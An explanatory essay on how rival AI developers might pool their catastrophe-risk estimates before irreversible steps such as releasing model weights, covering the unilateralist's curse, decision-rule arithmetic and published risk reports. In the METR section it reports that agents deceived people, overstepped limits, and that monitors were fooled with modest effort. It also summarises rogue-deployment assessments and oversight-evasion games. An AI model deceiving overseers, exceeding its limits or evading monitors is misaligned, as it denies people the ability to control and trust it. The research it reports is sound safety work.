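# Combining rival AI developers' risk estimates before irreversible steps

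## What developers' risk estimates are and why anyone would combine them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sometimes have to decide whether to take steps they cannot reverse. The clearest example is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Once other people have copied them, the developer cannot recall them, even if the model later helps someone build a biological weapon or behaves in ways that nobody can control.

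Several developers may be able to take an irreversible step at about the same time, and each will have its own estimate of how likely the step is to end in catastrophe. Each can act on its own estimate, or they can combine their estimates first and act on the result. Forecasting researchers, decision theorists and nuclear safety engineers have studied how to combine such estimates for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

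### Probabilities, odds and pooling

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, often written as a percentage. It can describe a frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads, but for a catastrophe that happens once or never, it describes how strongly someone expects the event, given what they know. A forecaster is well calibrated when the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and the events she gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Calibration shows up only over many forecasts, so the outcome of one release is not enough to judge a developer's estimate. If a developer put the risk at 1% and the release went well, the estimate may have been right, or the true risk may have been 20% and the developer lucky.

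Odds express the same belief as a ratio, p/(1−p), which is the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The running example has five developers, A to E, each considering whether to release a comparable model. The developers and their numbers are invented.

| Developer | Chance of catastrophe | Odds | Log-odds |
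|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| C | 3% | 3 to 97 | −3.48 |
| D | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| E | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

Log-odds are useful because they show proportional differences between small probabilities. B's estimate is ten times A's, while E's is only twice D's. The gap in log-odds is therefore larger between A and B (2.3) than between D and E (0.8), even though A and B differ by less than one percentage point and D and E differ by ten.

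Pooling means combining several probability estimates of the same event into one. The mean of the five estimates is 6.8%, the median is 3%, and averaging the log-odds gives 2.4%. A group that had agreed to release only if the pooled estimate was below 5% would therefore hold back if it used the mean and go ahead if it used either of the other methods. Averaging is meaningless if the developers are estimating different events, for example if A means the death of most of humanity and E means any disaster that kills a thousand people.

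### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose each of the five thinks a release is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. A and B, whose estimates are below that, publish their weights, while C, D and E keep theirs private. The other three's caution then protects nobody, because a catastrophe from a public model would not be limited to the customers of the company that released it. A's release alone would have exposed everyone to the risk, so the decision in effect rested on A's estimate of 0.1%, the lowest of the five.

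Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this pattern in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the actor who most underestimates the harm tends to decide, so the step happens too often. In one of their imagined cases, twenty nations can each cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree. In one of their real cases, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. A grazier named Thomas Austin did so in 1859, having concluded that a few rabbits could do little harm, and the animals destroyed large areas of farmland.

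This can happen without greed or recklessness. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, every actor wants only the common good, and each one's errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. The group is still too optimistic, because its action depends on the most hopeful estimate. When errors are about as large as the harm itself, four or five independent actors are enough to give a harmful step a roughly even chance of being taken. Auctions have the same structure. If many bidders each make a fair guess at what an oil field is worth, the winner is usually someone who guessed too high, and more bidders make the overpayment worse.

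Real AI companies also have self-interested reasons to go ahead. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, mentions pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast. Those motives make the problem worse, but the curse would exist even without them.

The problem is worse when a step is irreversible. If a mistake can be undone, the harm is limited to the wasted effort and whatever damage occurred before anyone noticed, but published model weights cannot be recalled. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any single actor can block a step, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and worthwhile steps are taken too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Giving every developer a veto would therefore replace one distortion with another, though one may be much more harmful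 than the other.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity": an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's excess tendency to act. They first suggest that everyone share data and reasoning until they agree. But they note that sharing may be impractical, or even dangerous because the information may itself be the hazard, and that people often still disagree after seeing the same information. Pooling estimates requires less, because a developer can state a probability without giving a rival the evidence behind it, and the group can reach a joint number while its members still disagree.

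### Noise, selection and shared bias

How much pooling helps depends on what is wrong with the estimates, and three kinds of error matter.

Random noise is the scatter from teams running different tests, weighing the results differently and having different hunches. If the true chance of catastrophe in the example is 3%, then A and B are too low, D and E are too high, and C happens to be right. Averaging the estimates partly cancels these errors.

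The selection effect turns that harmless scatter into a bad decision. It is the optimism that results from letting the most optimistic of several noisy estimates decide. If the true risk is 3% and the tolerance is 2%, nobody should release, but A and B do. Pooling directly addresses this error, but only if the developers act on the pooled estimate.

Shared bias is an error in the same direction in every estimate. If the true risk is 30%, all five developers' estimates are too low, and so is any average of them, since it must fall between 0.1% and 20%. In 1954, the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). Averaging the predictions of ten physicists who all made that assumption would have given 6 megatons with high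 confidence.

Comparing the five numbers reveals the noise in them, because they differ, but not any bias they share. Developers that all rely on the same benchmarks, or all trust the same argument for why their models behave well, could agree closely and all be wrong.

### Figures from individual people

Most of the risk estimates the public hears come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists his estimate with three others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had put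 the risk as high as 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

These look like ready material for an average, and they are not. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction, and of those two only Hubinger attached a period to it. Things could go really, really badly with most people still alive. In its explainer Axios has a range of 10–25% for Amodei, this time for "a catastrophic outcome", and warns that some people who talk of doom mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. All four were speaking for themselves. And all four were speaking about AI in general, whereas a developer deciding on a release needs to know what that release would add. (Some surveys do define their events precisely, which helps a good deal.)

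Estimates can also change when people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a critical essay, quotes Hubinger as saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", then a few lines later restates this as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. The restatement cuts the period by more than half, so pooling the two versions would combine answers to different questions.

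Her main complaint is that such figures aren't based on data and that expressing them as percentages makes them seem more authoritative than they are. Hinton largely agrees, telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". This criticism seems right about the precision of the numbers, but it is a less persuasive reason to do without them. A developer that releases a model without naming a probability has still acted as though the risk were below some level, and nobody outside can tell what that level was.

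Estimates given only in words are even less informative. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, saw "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. "Meaningful" might be 2% or 30%. Christiano also wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. This claim is strong but conditional, and to turn it into an overall probability he would have to say how likely the condition is.

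### Ratings in words

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own activities. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) gives the overall ratings in words. The rating is "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for help to small groups seeking known chemical or biological weapons, "very low" for automated research and development, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the harm that sabotage might do. This is a proportional rise, so the resulting probability can't be calculated without the starting likelihood.

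Anthropic also distinguishes marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose, from absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Anyone collecting estimates would have to keep the two separate, because the difference is large when developers resemble one another. Five companies could each honestly report a tiny marginal risk, reasoning that the other four would go ahead anyway, and pooling those estimates would hide the serious risk that all five were creating together.

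The next edition, from August 2026, came with a more formal argument. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic splits the risk from misaligned models (models that act against what their developers intend) into several types. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. A numerical risk estimate has the same structure, but Anthropic rates each factor in words. For kinds of misalignment it has already seen, it rates the probability as high and both the expected harm and the unmitigated share as low. These ratings can't be multiplied until someone decides what numbers they stand for.

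In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while he leaned towards "medium". He may think the danger is many times greater than Anthropic does, or he may only use the words differently. On automated research, he quotes the company as saying "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A developer's estimate would thus already pool differing views from within the company, and someone there would have to choose how to combine them.

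Much of Anthropic's case rests on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that would expose them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. If several developers rely on the same claim, their reassuring estimates could share a bias, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

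### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest thing to a joint assessment is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose, a single public report.

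METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this meant that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months.

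Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

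METR pooled the companies' evidence rather than their risk estimates. It assessed four companies and reached a single verdict in words, and no company stated a probability. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell whether the risk was similar at all four or concentrated at one. This hides the disagreement that a rule for pooling estimates needs as input. But the approach let METR see raw material that the companies were unlikely to show each other.

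Any participant could leave METR's exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others began and left. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, the remaining companies will look safer than the industry is. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this openly only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR discloses these terms and admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was a real advantage over a later, smaller review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose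 that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it made no redactions.

METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026, but no second four-company report had appeared by early December. METR's publications that autumn were narrower. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models that were already public in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Two studies of Anthropic alone also appeared that month. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, so the two differed on a measurable question despite agreeing that the risk was low.

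The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why rivals might share risk estimates even when they won't share the reasoning behind them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A competitor reading the published version gets METR's conclusion but only part of the evidence for it.

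### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, proposed that companies building superintelligence should each calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of it. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test only after satisfying himself that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark's own estimate was 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which summarises a Guardian report.

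The founding example is less reliable than it sounds. In the press version, Compton's number was slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the proposal, calls the story apocryphal and gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 33,000, which is some ninety times higher.

The paper shows what a calculation might look like. Engels and colleagues note that other dangerous technologies have numerical limits, such as the US limit of fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor. To work towards something similar for AI, they had language models play games in which a weaker "Guard" tries to stop a stronger "Houdini" from evading its oversight. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points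 stronger in general ability. In chess, a gap of that size gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate overseers they considered, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a contest over hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory.

These failure rates are calculated, but they depend heavily on the game chosen. A company that used the debating game would report a failure rate near one half, while one that used the escape simulation would report nine in ten. Engels and colleagues concede that the simulation differs greatly from a real escape. A calculated percentage can therefore depend on as much judgement as a guessed one, though others can see where that judgement was made.

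Tegmark had a second reason for wanting several companies to calculate the risk. According to PC Gamer, he believes that a standardised approach, agreed and calculated by multiple companies, would create the political pressure needed to make them comply. Agreement could therefore help persuade governments and companies to act, even if it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and disagreement could weaken that pressure. In PC Gamer's account, Tegmark does not explain what should happen if companies calculating in good faith reach answers as far apart as 0.1% and 20%.

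## How much each rule corrects the optimism of acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with a small mathematical model. It gives the probability that a group takes a harmful step when each member acts on its own estimate. With a little more arithmetic, it also gives the error rates of other decision rules.

### The model

Each step has a true value, V, which is positive if the step would leave the world better off and negative if worse off. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. An actor takes the step if its own estimate is positive, so one positive estimate is enough for the step to be taken.

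Suppose V is negative, so that everyone should hold back. An actor goes wrong only if its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each actor then correctly holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N hold back is that number multiplied by itself N times, and the probability that somebody wrongly acts is

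1 − F(−V)^N

As long as each actor has some chance of making a big enough mistake, this climbs towards certainty as N grows.

V can also stand for a risk estimate, if it measures how far the risk lies below the highest risk worth taking. The estimates from developers A to E have a standard deviation of about 2.2 in log-odds, or a factor of nearly nine in the odds. If errors are typically that large and 2% is again the highest risk worth taking, a release's true risk is about 15% at V = −1 and about 0.2% at V = +1, so anyone who knew the true risk would find either decision easy.

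### Five developers under five rules

If the five developers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, each developer's error stays below 1 with probability 84.1%. Each developer therefore wrongly favours the step 15.9% of the time. A group that always lets the same developer decide has the same error rate.

If any developer may act alone, a wrong step is avoided only when all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42.2%, so at least one developer wrongly goes ahead 57.8% of the time. If the most pessimistic developer decides, the wrong step happens only when all five are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.159 to the fifth power, or 0.01%.

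The median of five estimates is positive when at least three of them are, so a group that follows the median gets the same answer as one that takes a majority vote. There are ten ways to choose which three developers are wrong, five ways to choose four, and one way for all five to be wrong:

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ = 3.1%

Taking the mean partly cancels the errors. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. A harmful step looks good only if that average exceeds 1, or 2.24 standard deviations, which happens 1.3% of the time.

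When V is +1, the relevant mistake is missing a good step. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the same calculations apply with the two extreme rules swapped.

| Rule | Harmful step taken (V = −1) | Good step blocked (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One fixed developer decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Median, or majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Mean | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Most pessimistic developer decides | 0.01% | 57.8% |

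Most of the improvement in the harmful case comes from ending the selection effect. Letting one fixed developer decide, instead of letting any developer act, removes nearly three-quarters of the wrong decisions, even though that developer knows no more than before and consults nobody. Pooling the developers' estimates then removes most of the remaining noise.

The mean does better than the median here because it uses the size of each estimate as well as its sign. No rule could beat it under these assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the average is then the group's best joint estimate, even if everyone shares all their information. Real errors may not follow a bell curve, though, and one wild estimate can move the mean a long way while barely moving the median.

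The gap between the rules also depends on how bad the step is. At V = −0.5, somebody acts wrongly 84% of the time when anyone may act, against 13% under the mean. At V = −2, the figures are 11% and practically zero. Acting alone therefore goes wrong most often on steps that are only slightly harmful, where mistakes do less harm. The gap also widens with more developers. With ten of them and V = −1, somebody acts wrongly 82% of the time when anyone may act, against less than 0.1% under the mean.

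These results assume that developers' errors are independent. When developers share errors, the mean and the median correct much less of the optimism. We also can't tell from the table whether a group should let the most pessimistic developer decide, because that depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a missed benefit.

### Raising the bar without talking

Rivals may be unwilling or unable to exchange estimates. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues borrow a remedy from auctions, where a bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than the object seems to be worth. The bidder asks what the object would be worth if this bid were the highest, because the bid matters only in that case. A developer should likewise ask how good a release would be if its own estimate were the most favourable and everyone else had decided against it.

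To quantify this, they also assume that the value of such steps, V, varies around zero with the same spread as the errors. A lone actor should then take any step it estimates to be above 0. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1, which is one standard deviation.

Solving their equation for five actors gives a threshold of about 1.1. With that threshold, a step with V = −1 goes ahead about 8% of the time, and the group misses a step with V = +1 about 5% of the time. This is clearly better than relying on one fixed developer and clearly worse than using the median, which seems reasonable for a method that requires no communication. Armstrong (2012) showed in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that when actors want the same thing and all follow the best common strategy, none can do better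 by departing from it alone.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, considers how far reasoning alone could correct this optimism, using a simpler game in which each actor sees either "good" or "bad" evidence. In one example, there are fifteen actors, each with evidence that is right 75% of the time. If everyone acts on "good" and holds back on "bad", an actor who sees "good" can reason that its choice matters only if the other fourteen hold back, which would mean they all saw "bad". So it should hold back too. But the others can reason the same way, and if they all hold back whatever they saw, their inaction no longer reveals their evidence, and it makes sense again for an actor to follow its own.

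Rational actors can escape the loop by acting on good evidence only some of the time, at random. For these fifteen actors, that is about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful step then goes ahead 43% of the time, down from 99% when everyone follows the evidence. If the actors can vote, majority rule lowers it to 2%.

More careful work by each actor has similar limits. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about groups campaigning for AI systems that might have minds, considers ten organisations that each judge hard cases correctly 90% of the time. All ten are right only about 35% of the time. If internal and external reviews cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, all ten are right 74% of the time. A majority vote among the ten without those reviews would endorse the harmful step less than 0.02% of the time, again if their errors were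 independent.

### What the rules demand of competitors

Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. This works because height has nothing to do with optimism, so the most optimistic member is no more likely than anyone else to make the decision. In their calculations, this rule does nearly as well overall as the raised threshold. They don't recommend it, because nothing protects the group from the tallest member's biases and hardly anyone would agree to it. For AI companies, it would mean four of them accepting the decision of a competitor that might profit from it.

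A raised threshold avoids that problem but requires more knowledge. A developer has to know roughly how many others could take the step, how large everyone's errors are and whether those errors are independent. It also has to trust the others to be equally strict. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because a company that releases a model can always claim its estimate cleared the higher threshold.

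A vote is easier to verify than a mean and requires only a yes or no from each company. Taking the mean requires each company to report its estimate honestly, and a company that wanted a particular result could exaggerate. Under both rules, a developer has to accept being overruled but needn't change its mind, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought."

One precedent is the 1974 agreement by a large group of American microbiologists to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

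The outcome of a vote also depends on who may take part. If only actors able to take the step may vote, the electorate leaves out anyone who judged it too dangerous and stopped developing the means. An AI company that had declined to build a certain kind of model would have no say on its release, and the remaining voters would lean towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding any actor that plans to proceed whatever the result, because it can influence the others' decision while giving up nothing itself. They leave both questions open.

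### Do people hold back when others can act?

There would be less need for any of these rules if people already allowed for the curse. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do so in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and ran three supplementary studies with another 847. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. Everyone who could force an outcome had the same goal but different information about whether that outcome would serve it.

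People often forced an outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes passed up a step that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility reduced the excess.

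One of the games shows how little people adjust. Baldava describes it in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint with a stated chance of being right, from 51% to 100%, and decides how strong a hint for B has to be before insisting on it.

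The best threshold rises with the size of the group, from about 75% for three people to about 96% for forty. In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, people playing for one cent set theirs at about 76% in groups of three, which is almost exactly right, but at only about 77% in groups of forty. If all forty used that threshold, at least one of them would insist on B in nearly nine out of ten cases where the prize was in A.

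Playing for a dollar raised people's thresholds by about four points, to roughly 80%. That is more caution than three people need and nearly enough for five, for whom the best threshold is about 82%. Frontier developers are few and know that the stakes are high, so they may be in the more favourable position that Lewis and colleagues found. But a company might gain a great deal from being first, unlike a player in the box game, who gains nothing from it.

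Evidence from auctions is mixed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), an economic theory paper, cites experiments in which the winner's curse persisted despite high stakes and moderate experience, including one in which construction managers with real bidding experience did no better than students. By contrast, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid very rationally. Those firms could learn from many earlier sales, but nobody can learn that way from a catastrophe that happens once. *Cursed Rationalizability* makes a similar point about companies and offshore tracts that are sold only once.

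### Objections

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, writes that the mathematical argument "has the advantage of being true" but asks where it matters in practice. He thinks institutions often already handle the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who try things most people expect to fail. International negotiations make countries share their estimates before anyone acts.

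Armstrong names three areas where such protection is missing: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Future AI is given as an example of all three. There is little data on extreme risks, so people have to rely on models, and different models give very different answers. This makes the errors in the formula larger, and an unusually optimistic actor is more likely to go ahead with something very harmful.

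*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, is more critical. It cites people who did good by defying those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who fought for handwashing, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that society already discourages such people through loyalty, punishment and the habit of going along with the group, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. Where caution is needed, the essay recommends arguing about the specific harm.

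Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have helped. In the 2013 version, they admitted that it seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. They dropped Galileo from the 2016 version but kept the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

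They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Humanity may also have been lucky, having in effect taken one large gamble on science that happened to succeed, but luck would be no reason to reject the principle now. Or the curse may have been useful because it offset excessive deference to authority. If that deference is still strong, removing the curse alone could make matters worse, as they acknowledged in 2013.

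This last worry seems weak for AI releases, because commercial pressure already favours going ahead and there is no obvious excess of caution for the curse to offset. The historical examples are also a poor match. Hospitals could have dropped the handwashing Semmelweis introduced if he had been wrong. Stanislav Petrov, also on the essay's list, was the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He held back when acting might have started a nuclear war.

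Two objections are harder to answer. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the model applies only to actors who share a goal, which Galileo and the Church did not. Competing AI companies share one only in part, and a company that would profit from a release may favour it even with a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk, so pooling estimates can't fix this problem. The 2013 version also warned that the principle could help already powerful groups coordinate, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. Rival companies that jointly decide when to release their products would need to show that they were limiting a danger rather than competition.

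## Deciding what to pool: one overall probability or the steps towards it

The rules compared so far all assume that the developers are estimating the same thing, so the group has to agree on a question. It also has to choose whether each developer gives a single overall probability or a separate probability for each step towards catastrophe. In a simple example with two developers, this choice moves the pooled estimate from 1% to almost 7%.

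### Wording the question

A usable question names the event, the period, the step that the developers are judging and the alternative to it. The alternative is easy to forget, but without it nobody can work out the added risk of the step:

added risk = P(catastrophe if taken) − P(catastrophe if not taken)

Suppose a developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the weights of any model of a certain kind become public, and 1% if none do. It is 90% sure that a rival will publish such a model anyway. If "not taken" means only that this developer holds back, the risk without its release is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%, and its release adds 0.4 percentage points. If "not taken" means that nobody releases such a model, its release adds 4 points. Anthropic's distinction between marginal and absolute risk reflects the same problem. A group that can hold back all its members should measure the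 added risk against the case where nobody releases such a model.

Developers should report both probabilities as well as the difference, because an added risk of one percentage point could be a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% or from 30% to 31%. The difference can also be negative, if public weights would help defenders more than attackers, and a negative number can't be converted to odds or log-odds for averaging.

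The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a good model of precise wording. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. The event was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than one in ten people within five years, counting only those who were alive when the five years began. Respondents estimated its probability by three dates in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave these answers:

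| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With no scenario attached, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

No developer can choose slow or rapid progress for the whole world, so the four-point gap between the scenarios in 2050 doesn't measure the risk that one developer's decision would add. The gap is also a difference between two medians, which may not equal the median of each respondent's own difference. The Institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk, because it worked out each respondent's share before taking the median, which was 67% under rapid progress. Developers who pool by median should likewise calculate each developer's difference before pooling, though the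 order doesn't matter if they use the mean.

Small changes to the definition of the event produce very different estimates. When the Institute asked the same panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, used a threshold between those two, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. The panels also differed, so wording can't explain the whole gap, but averaging 10% from one survey with 0.3% from the other would be a mistake.

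Risk estimates also depend on the conditions assumed, as the gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios shows. The Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) now also collects weekly forecasts from several frontier AI models, including how the risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected.

Precise wording also lets people agree afterwards on whether the event happened. LEAP's respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

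But a precise question can be so long that people misread it. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that respondents had probably misunderstood an earlier LEAP question because it was long and complex and lacked a reminder of what they were estimating. The LEAP team corrected its report to reflect the question it had actually asked, but maintained that the main findings stood. Five developers are few enough that each can restate the event in its own words before giving a number, as a check against misreading.

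People who define a risk in the same way can still disagree widely about its probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group of worried specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. Nobody can tell from those two numbers alone why the groups' estimates differ.

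### Splitting the risk into steps

One way to find out is decomposition, which means breaking the overall probability into steps that must all happen. If catastrophe requires a misaligned model and a failure of the safeguards against it, then

P(catastrophe) = P(model is misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, given that it is misaligned)

The words "given that" are essential because the second number is the chance that safeguards fail if the model is misaligned, which may differ greatly from the chance that they fail in general.

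Developers would need a common list of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps for six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Its pathway for biological weapons starts with a model that has dangerous biological knowledge, passes through the release of a pathogen and ends in mass injury and death. The pathways don't include probabilities, but developers could add them.

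Now suppose that developers A and B answer both questions, with figures separate from the five estimates in the running example. In the first case, A thinks misalignment is quite likely but trusts the safeguards, while B thinks misalignment is unlikely but expects little from the safeguards. In the second case, A is pessimistic about both steps and B is optimistic about both.

| | A: misaligned, safeguards fail | B: misaligned, safeguards fail | Mean of overall figures | Product of mean steps |
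|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.5, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.5 | 1% | 6.8% |
| Second case | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.02 | 12.5% | 6.8% |

In the first case, both developers put the overall risk at 1%, so the mean is also 1%. If the group averages each step first, it gets 26% each for misalignment and failed safeguards. Multiplying these gives 6.8%, almost seven times the risk that both developers estimated. In the second case, averaging the steps first gives a lower estimate, 6.8% instead of the 12.5% from averaging the overall figures.

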